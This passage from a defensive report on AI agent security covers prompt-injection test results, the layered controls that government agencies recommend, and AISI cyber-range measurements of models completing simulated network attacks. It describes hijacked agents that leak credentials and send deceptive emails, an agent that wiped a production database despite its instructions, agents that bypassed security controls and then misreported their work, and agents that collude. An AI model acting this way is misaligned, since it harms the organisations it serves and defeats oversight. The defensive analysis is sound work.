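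The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI then worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK's AISI to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know the target in detail.

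Both measurements used the same model, so the whole difference came from the attackers' effort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between the two results is still a good reason to distrust any low score based only on old attacks.

Repeating the attacks also raised their success rate. Five of the injected tasks, including the theft and ransom task, succeeded 57% of the time on average when CAISI tried each attack once. After 25 tries, the average rose to 80%. CAISI also warns against relying on the average, because it gives a harmless email the same weight as a mass theft of files.

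In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent deceptive emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. NIST released the result with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so the comparison also served a political purpose. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but an average ratio doesn't show how often either group of agents followed the malicious instructions.

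By July 2026, CAISI had a private test, HijackEval, which places attacks in synthetic emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied it to a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. For each model, the testers took 31 public attacks, picked the one that worked best on a practice set, and measured it on a separate set of scenarios. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

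CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds of these attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one attacker task and one way of delivering it. CAISI also ran the US models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on and the open-weight models without any, as someone hosting them would probably run them. The results therefore compare whole products, and some of the gap may come from the safeguards.

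### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their competition, hosted by the AI security company Gray Swan, drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply.

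Dziemian and colleagues count 8,648 successful attacks, about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model was successfully attacked at least once. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

When the researchers reran successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds a good template may need only small changes to use it on very different agents.

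These rates don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages an outsider would rarely have. But they got only one message per attempt and couldn't adjust it to the agent's response. The organisers also asked for filters to be off. Anthropic proposed the competition, and staff from several of the developers under test co-wrote the paper, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same broad findings.

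### The newest rates

Some recent models do far better. According to TechFeed, Anthropic built a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks with Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on it, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic, no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios.

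Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, and its results suggest that an organisation's choice of model can matter a great deal. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that 15 attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

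The setting can matter as much. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. Buyers also struggle to compare developers' own figures. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave injection results for four settings, OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, and Google gave no injection results.

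### What happens over a hundred attempts

Even with a success rate of 2% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, if the attempts are independent. An agent that reads outside email may well receive 100 attempts, since sending them costs almost nothing.

However, repeated attempts are probably not independent. Suppose 2% is an average over 100 agents, of which two always fall for an attack and 98 never do. Repeating the attack 100 times would still compromise only those two. Real agents differ less sharply, but early attempts still succeed on the easy cases, so later attempts face mostly hard ones. The published figures fit this pattern, and the table compares some of them with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from a Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists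 prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker a lot, but less than the simple formula predicts.

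A large number of attempts may also contain little variety. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a bigger collection of successful attacks can contain the same attack many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

Real attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from failure. CAISI's red teamers raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81% by studying one model, and repeating the old attacks would not show what such an effort could achieve. The actual rate could therefore be higher or lower than 87%.

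This weakens a defence that only filters inputs. Suppose a filter stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, lowering the success rate from 2% to 1%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To bring that chance down to 5%, the filter would have to stop about 39 of every 40 attacks that would otherwise succeed. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 lowered the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is a real improvement, but the attacker was still more likely than not to succeed.

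Wording that gets past a filter once will probably get past it again, including at every other organisation that uses the same product. Once a hidden instruction gets through, the damage depends on what the agent can access and do.

Filtering is more useful when someone monitors the results. David C expects most attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so he recommends logging what the model reads and does and responding to failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. If a filter discards suspicious emails without alerting anyone, the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. An alert after the first few emails gives the organisation a chance to stop the agent before many more arrive.

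## The controls the agencies ask for, applied to one agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate behaviour risks with a scenario in which a company sets up an agent to install software patches on its devices and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch on every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

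Firewall logs record which connections entered or left the network. Deleting them is probably not the insider's final aim, but it would hide an earlier or later step, such as copying customer records to an outside server. The request needs no technical trick, and it even sounds reasonable, because administrators do clear out old logs. It succeeds because of five things:

1. The agent accepts a task from someone with no authority over patches or logs.
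2. The model treats the deletion as part of the job.
3. The agent has a tool that can delete files.
4. Its account has the right to delete the firewall logs.
5. The deletion takes effect at once, before anyone has looked at the request.

Breaking any one of these links would protect the logs, but the agencies recommend several overlapping layers of control because any single layer may fail. Their recommendations are enough to rebuild the update agent, although the agencies don't do this themselves.

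### Who is asking, and with which credentials

The company first gives the agent its own cryptographic identity, usually a pair of linked keys. The agent signs requests with the private key, and other systems check the signature with the public key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want a registry that ties each agent's identity to an approved role. Systems refuse any agent or key not listed there, and staff regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running.

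A separate identity stops outsiders from posing as the agent and keeps the agent's actions apart from those of human administrators in the records. It would not have stopped the insider, who used the genuine agent. To break link 1, the company also has to check who is giving the order. The agencies recommend checking callers against user groups and requiring cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. The harness could then reject any patch order that nobody in the IT group had signed, although a malicious member of that group would still get through.

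The company then replaces the agent's standing access with credentials that expire when the job ends. For Tuesday's patch, the agent might receive a two-hour credential for the software folders on the office laptops. The expiry helps against theft, because a credential stolen on Tuesday is useless on Wednesday, but it does little against this insider, who attached the deletion to a genuine patch job and so made the request while the credential was valid. The narrow scope helps more here. It breaks link 4, because a credential for laptop folders doesn't work on the server that stores the firewall logs.

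### Checking every call and limiting the tools

The agencies want a central policy service to check identity and authorisation for each request. Before running a tool, the harness sends this service the proposed action, its target, and the identities of the agent and the person who asked. The service applies written rules and approves or refuses the action. If the rules require both the agent and the person to be authorised for an action, the agent can no longer serve as a confused deputy. For example, an insider who isn't allowed to delete firewall logs can't get the agent to delete them.

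Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports similar advice from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They consider default-deny for tool calls the most critical pattern in agent security. Under default-deny, the harness refuses any call that no rule permits. AWS sells security services, so it has a commercial interest, but the pattern doesn't require its products. Rittenhouse and Johnson apply the same thinking to data, saying that an agent shouldn't be able to read a record that the person it acts for can't open through the company's normal software.

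A policy service checks what an action is but can't reliably check why someone wants it. It would approve a harmful package if the rules allowed that package, so the company also needs to limit what the agent can attempt.

The agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions. The update agent needs perhaps five tools: one each to list devices, fetch an approved patch, install it, restart a device and check the version afterwards. None of them deletes logs, so link 3 breaks however the model interprets "clean up".

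An allow list restricts little if it includes a broad tool such as a command line, which would let the agent delete files again and do nearly everything else. The installer also needs limits, because a patch is a program and often runs with high privileges. An agent that could install any package could install one that deletes logs, so the installer should accept only packages that IT staff have approved. The agencies also suggest deny lists, but these are weaker because someone has to anticipate each dangerous action.

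### Protecting the logs and asking a person

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend isolating agents in enclaves (closed-off parts of a system) and giving them no write access to logs. The firewalls could send their records straight to a server outside the agent's enclave, and the harness could add the agent's own actions through a channel that accepts only new entries. The agent may still read the logs, for instance to find out why a download failed. This breaks link 4 a second time, because the agent has no route to the log server even if someone mistakenly issues an overly broad credential.

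A separate job under a different account can delete old logs. If a deletion request does reach the agent, the agencies want the system to quarantine it until a person reviews and approves it, which breaks link 5.

They also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. In the scenario, a model that has classified the deletion as routine tidying would probably also classify it as not needing approval. Rittenhouse and Johnson likewise send high-impact actions to a person regardless of the model's confidence score.

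The reviewer should see the action itself, such as deleting 90 days of firewall logs at the request of someone in sales. The reviewer should not rely on the agent's description, because a hijacked agent may conceal what it is doing.

### Recovery and phased deployment

If the other controls fail, the company needs to know what happened and be able to undo it. The agencies ask for full logs of agents' tool use and for rollback mechanisms that return a system to known-good agent behaviour. This kind of rollback would restore the agent's earlier configuration but not deleted files. To make those files recoverable, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend immutable backups, which nobody can alter, in storage that can't be accessed with the agent's credentials, Help Net Security reports.

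A company can't back up somebody else's system. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

The agencies recommend deploying an agent in phases, with access and autonomy increasing as experience justifies it. The update agent might at first only report missing patches, then install them on ten test laptops, and later on office laptops in batches. This exposes mistakes well, since a bad patch breaks ten laptops before it can break 3,000, but it is less effective at exposing attackers, who can wait for the last phase. Patching every device in a company is not low-risk, so an organisation that took the agencies' low-risk limit literally would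 keep the agent in its early phases.

### Sorting the agent's actions

The agencies leave organisations to devise their own scale for an action's impact, likelihood and reversibility. Here, likelihood means the chance that an action turns out to be wrong or that someone misuses it. For the update agent, the scale might look roughly like this.

| Action | Impact | Likelihood | Reversible? | Safeguard |
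|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report which devices lack a patch | Low | Medium | Yes | Logging only |
| Install an approved patch on ten test laptops | Low | Medium | Yes, by reinstalling | Allow list, automatic check afterwards |
| Install it on every laptop | High | Low after the test | Partly and slowly | One human approval, batches, automatic stop |
| Restart a live server | High | Medium | Yes, except for the lost service time | Human approval, fixed time window |
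| Delete firewall logs | High | Low, except in an attack | No | No access, quarantine of any request |
| Change its own permissions | High | Low, except in an attack | Partly | Outright ban |

The likelihood column is the weakest. The agent almost never deletes logs in its ordinary work, but an insider can make it do so at any time. A company that multiplied impact by everyday likelihood would score log deletion too low. It seems safer to choose safeguards by impact and reversibility, and to use likelihood mainly to decide which to build first.

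Calling an action low-risk also takes evidence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Britain's NCSC has published a framework for estimating the risk of automating a defensive action. The lowest-risk actions often advise a person and don't change a system, like the one in the first row of the table. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks researchers still need to work out how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. Restarting a quiet server, for example, may interrupt a service that nobody knew depended on it.

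### Controls that don't depend on the model

Several of these controls apply a principle from Rittenhouse and Johnson, "The model is never the control". The credential's narrow scope, the check on every call, the allow list and the separate log server would protect the logs even if an attacker completely controlled the model's output.

Other recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners depend on how well a model behaves. They include "do-not-do" rules in the agent's instructions, a clear order of priority among instructions, and training on examples of attacks. Filters and checking agents that rely on AI models have a similar weakness, because an attacker's wording can affect how well they work. All of these measures act on link 2, where the model treats the deletion as part of its job, but none breaks it reliably. They can still make harmful attempts less frequent,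 which leaves less for the other controls to catch.

Human approval belongs in neither group. If the harness enforces it, it doesn't depend on the model, but it still depends on the reviewer's attention.

Recent cases show why an organisation shouldn't rely on instructions alone. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions an agent that wiped the production database of the startup PocketOS in nine seconds. This is probably the case that Crowell & Moring described, in which the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands but its access allowed them. Better models may not solve this problem soon. OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it had trouble staying within a task's scope and seeking authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet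 the bar" (*'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*).

The first group of controls, too, works only if the software that enforces it is sound. According to Live Science, OpenAI has said that its agents affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems. The agencies therefore recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get around its safeguards.

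The agencies don't report how much any of their controls reduces incidents. The case for the first group therefore rests mainly on logic, since an account without the right to delete a file can't delete it. Some figures exist for safeguards that act on the model's inputs and behaviour, such as the prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 with and without those safeguards.

Organisations with a lot of "shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without official approval) paid $670,000 more per breach on average, according to IBM's 2025 breach research, cited by Help Net Security. This is a correlation, and a company that loses track of its AI tools may well have other weaknesses that make breaches expensive.

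### ASD's guidance on harnesses

Most of the controls that don't depend on the model sit in the harness or in services that it calls. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has published on harnesses twice since the joint guidance. The first publication was about capability and came out on 13 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026). In it, ASD (2026) wrote that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model inside it. A good harness running mid-tier models can match top-tier models in cyber security work, which helps defenders on small budgets but also helps attackers.

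The second document, from September, covers the risks of agent systems. In *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, ASD says the harness influences security, governance and operational risks. iTnews reports in *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* that the agency urges controls in the harness. This is close to David C's view of prompt injection.

The September guidance emphasises the harness, which the May guidance did not treat as a separate thing to secure. In May the agencies arranged their recommendations by stage (design, development, deployment, operation) and mixed controls on the model's behaviour with controls around the model. A reader could adopt a dozen controls on behaviour and feel well protected. An organisation that starts from the harness is more likely to ask what happens if the model is wrong.

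The update agent has all three kinds of risk. For security, the harness determines whether a proposed deletion runs. Governance includes who may change the permission rules and what record is kept of the change. An operational problem might arise if the harness crashed after patching half the laptops and then restarted from the beginning.

A company that examined only the model would have missed the excessive write access in the original design, because that access was not a property of the model. In the United Nations University report on harnesses, Liu concludes that evaluators should assess the whole system, including its tools, permissions and recovery procedures. A company should therefore repeat its tests when it changes the harness, even if it keeps the same model.

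### The NCSC's shorter advice

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's summary of the joint guidance, published in May 2026, asks organisations to decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The update agent's company might have noticed its mistake when someone had to approve write access across the file system.

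The eight practices the NCSC lists come from ETSI EN 304 223, an international standard for AI security. Most of them also appear in the joint guidance, including least privilege, temporary credentials, secure default settings and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The NCSC also asks for incident plans for when an agent fails, is misused or can no longer be controlled. The list is short enough for a small company to work through.

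Under the NCSC's guidance, the final decision depends on whether the organisation can understand, monitor and contain the agent. The original update agent fails on containment because it can write almost anywhere, and it does badly on monitoring because it can delete records that investigators would need. The rebuilt agent does much better on both.

Understanding is harder to judge. A workable reading is that the organisation knows every action open to the agent and the worst that each could do, since no agent would pass if understanding meant predicting everything it will do. The IT group could write this down in an afternoon for an agent with five narrow tools, but could not write it down at all if the tools included a command line.

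### Too many approvals and too many logs

People who approve similar requests all day tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The agencies ask for human approval in many places but don't discuss this problem or suggest how many requests a reviewer can handle. Suppose the update agent asks for approval for each of 3,000 laptops, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each request. Approving one patch would then take almost 17 hours.

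A single approval for the whole batch might take ten minutes, enough time to check the package, the device list and the requester's name. But one careless click would then cover every laptop, so the harness should install the patch in groups and stop if devices begin to fail. Keeping approvals rare also helps. A request to delete logs is easier to notice if the agent never makes one in its ordinary work.

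Monitoring has a similar volume problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory and the agent's internal reasoning. They recommend storage-efficient logging that loses no critical information, but do not specify which information is critical. For the update agent, a short permanent record could hold the requester, the tool, the target, the policy decision and the result. The company could keep the full text of the agent's context for a few weeks and then discard it, but it might then lose the information needed to explain an incident discovered later.

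The record of an agent's actions should come from the harness and the target systems, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that agents sometimes delete data or bypass a control and then report that everything went fine.

Detection tools tuned to human users can mistake an agent's normal activity for an attack, so Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on agents' behaviour before tuning the detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running throughout that month. An attack during the month could also be recorded as normal behaviour.

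Monitoring is also less useful when an agent acts quickly. Nobody could have read an alert and stopped the PocketOS deletion within nine seconds, though an automatic stop might have saved part of the database. When an action is both fast and irreversible, the organisation has to block it beforehand or rely on a backup.

### What is left for the agent to do

The rebuilt update agent is safer, but it is now quite similar to ordinary patch-management software. The agencies might not object, since they advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks. The agent can still do work that needs judgement, such as reading suppliers' notices, suggesting which patches are urgent and working out why an installation failed. Much of this work only produces advice for a person, which keeps the risk low.

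Restrictions can also make a company less secure. If a critical patch arrives on Friday evening and the only person who can approve it returns on Monday, every device stays vulnerable over the weekend. The company could agree beforehand that the agent may install certain urgent patches on certain devices without waiting for approval, accepting some risk of a faulty patch in return for a shorter period of exposure. Chismon says in ITPro that automated defence may struggle to keep up with automated attacks, because defenders risk breaking their own systems and so can't use agents as freely as attackers do.

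### Agents that check other agents

Having a second agent review the first seems to solve the problem of human reviewers getting tired. The agencies recommend a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy, and redundant agents that check each other's outputs. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones.

How much a second agent helps depends on whether its mistakes differ from the first agent's. If each agent misses 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If they run on the same model and read the same text, they may miss nearly the same 10%, in which case the second agent adds little protection for the money spent running it.

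Using a checker from another developer helps, but probably less than you would expect from the 1% figure, because many attacks in the Gray Swan competition worked on several models. Attacks that worked on one of the weakest models failed on the most resistant one, so a company would do better to choose a checker that is more resistant to attack than the agent it checks.

Connecting agents also creates new ways to fail. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* warns that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system. Agents can pass errors to one another, and they can begin to collude without anyone instructing them to.

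The company can reduce the overlap by controlling what the checker reads. If the second agent receives the insider's full message, it may also conclude that cleaning up the logs is a normal chore. If it receives only the proposed action, the target and the requester's department, it never sees the wording that could persuade it. That check is simple enough that a fixed rule in the policy service could do it without a second model.

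## Cyber ranges: measuring whether models can complete a whole attack

An organisation can redesign its own agent, as the company with the update agent did, but not the agents attackers use. How much defence it needs against those agents depends partly on how far they can get without human help. Evaluators measure this on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where they can try attacks without harming real systems. The UK's AISI has published results from its own ranges since early 2026.

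### What a range adds to isolated puzzles

AISI has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, first by questioning them in a chat and later with capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, where the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's April 2026 post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model succeeded at expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. No model could complete any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

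Each puzzle tests specific skills in isolation, and anyone who attempts one already knows that the system has an exploitable weakness. The intruder at the bus company could not be sure of that. A range tests technical skills along with searching, record-keeping and recovering from dead ends.

This also makes a poor result on a range harder to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a model may stall because it can't perform a particular step or because it can't sustain its planning over a long task.

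### How "The Last Ones" works

AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnets (sections of a network). The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe an attack chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. It includes reconnaissance, exploitation of weaknesses, credential theft, lateral movement, analysis of unfamiliar software, and steps that establish further access. The chain does not include gaining initial access because AISI starts the agent inside the network.

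The agent works in a simple loop with standard security-testing tools, and its harness summarises older history. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. If the context holds about 100,000 tokens, that allows roughly 1,000 rounds, because the model rereads the context each round.

AISI explicitly directs the model to attack the network. It tells the model whether it has completed the task but gives it no feedback on partial progress. The evaluators count the completed steps themselves, then report the average per attempt and the number of attempts that completed the whole attack. A model can complete many steps on average but rarely finish the attack.

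### Results from March to July 2026

AISI's first paper on its ranges, by Folkerts and colleagues, came out in 2026 and covered seven models. The strongest model before Mythos Preview was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and never finished. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, finishing in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps.

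Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking OT.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The model improved between checkpoints without a new release, so a test result can go out of date while the product's name stays the same.

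In July, AISI published its first comparison with open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reach the data at the end of the attack chain. A full run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices.

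Later that month, the UK and US institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 steps, while the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only 100 days before Kimi K3 came out, but a single completion is weak evidence that open-weight models have caught up. Kimi K3's average is much closer to that of Opus 4.6.

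### What it takes to finish 32 steps

The earlier calculation for a ten-step chain also applies to this 32-step range. If the steps are independent, a model that is 95% reliable at each one completes all 32 about 19% of the time (0.95³²), and one that is 98% reliable does so about 52% of the time. A model that completes the range 3 times in 10 would be about 96% reliable per step (0.3^(1/32)), and one that completes it 6 times in 10 would be about 98.4% reliable. Doubling the completion rate from 30% to 60% therefore only requires the failure rate per step to fall from 3.7% to 1.6%.

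McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of AISI's 71 CTF puzzles than older models did, and solved them more consistently over repeated attempts. The gains were largest on the hardest puzzles.

But the steps in an attack are not independent. An agent that overlooks a password early on may fail at several later steps that need it, and one that has mapped the network well will find much of the remaining attack easier. The steps also share one token budget, so an agent that uses 60 million tokens on a single obstacle has fewer left for the rest.

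The agent can also retry. Suppose each try at a step succeeds half the time, and a failed try does no lasting harm. With three tries per step, the agent has an 87.5% chance of passing each step and finishes the range 1% of the time. With five tries it finishes 36% of the time, and with seven, 78%. The agent is equally skilful in all three cases, so a high implied reliability per step may reflect persistence more than skill.

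Some steps are also much harder than others. AISI's figures for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint hint at this. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, so the seven unfinished ones averaged about 18. If every step were 96% reliable, unfinished attempts would stop after about 12 steps on average. The model seems to have completed the early steps more reliably than this and had most of its trouble later. Seven attempts are too few to be sure, but GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 also suggests a bottleneck.

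A defender would want to know where that bottleneck is, but the average number of steps is little help in finding it. Evaluators would need to publish where each attempt stopped.

### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model would finish. A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty: if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The table uses Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples, and converts each interval into reliability per step by treating the steps as independent.

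| Completed | Models | 95% interval for the completion rate | Implied reliability per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0–28% | at most 96% |
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3 | 2–40% | 88–97% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview (first checkpoint), GPT-5.5 | 11–60% | 93–98% |
| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 31–83% | 96–99% |

A single completion proves that the model can complete the whole attack under these conditions, however wide the interval around its completion rate. The results also show that completion is not rare for the newer Mythos checkpoint, since even the low end of its interval is nearly one attempt in three.

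The data don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better at The Last Ones than the older one. If both had a true completion rate of 45%, a gap of three or more completions in either direction would appear by chance about 26% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The data also don't show whether GPT-5.5 is better or worse than either checkpoint, and Opus 4.6 might have finished if AISI had given it another 20 attempts.

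These intervals account only for chance variation between attempts on a single network, so a company with a different network can't use them to estimate its own risk, however many attempts AISI runs. Testing many different ranges would help more, but AISI had only two in May.

### The effect of larger budgets

Until recently, a larger token budget rarely changed a test result. AISI explained in March that models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so they mostly spent the extra tokens without getting further. Larger budgets now do change results. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, no tested model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

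In McFadyen and colleagues' data, three of five models were still improving on the range at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to lack the ability to go further, while the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

Their test for levelling off is strict. They compare the average score at the full token budget with the score at half of it, and count growth as weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Doubling the budget is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the limit is about 0.3 percentage points, or a tenth of one step out of 32. With five attempts, one extra step in a single attempt would exceed that limit. No Mythos attempt seems to have gained a step in the second half of its budget, so those still unfinished at the halfway point were stuck.

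More tokens may still help with a better harness. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple design and describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do. An attacker with time to improve the harness might get past an obstacle that stopped AISI's agent.

### How quickly cyber skills are growing

AISI tracks the speed of progress with a separate measure, the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete with a chosen reliability, where length is the time a human expert would take. For example, AISI estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, at 80% reliability and with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI bases the measure on self-contained tasks from its narrow test suite and leaves out the ranges because two are too few to fit a trend.

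In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether their results are a one-off jump or part of a faster trend.

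The estimate for the newest models is especially uncertain because the suite has few tasks hard enough to challenge them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low token limit. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the suite and relied on estimates for the rest. The trend up to February is more robust, since leaving out any single model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

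The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the newest models continue long-term trends and don't represent a jump. It gives the example of a forecast from early 2025 that proved largely correct, which said that scores on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in a year.

AISI's comparison partly supports the Forum. Based on data from METR, a research non-profit, AISI calculates that time horizons for software tasks double every 4.2 months if Mythos Preview is excluded and every 4 months if it is included. Mythos Preview therefore hardly stands out in software engineering, though it does on AISI's cyber tasks. A forecast about general programming can't rule out a jump in cyber skills.

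Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records another argument from some sceptics, that Mythos Preview may be less exceptional than Anthropic suggested because GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cyber tests. Both models achieved 3 completions in 10, which fits this view. But defenders are no safer if a second company's model can do the same things.

### What the ranges leave out

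AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It concludes that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has network access.

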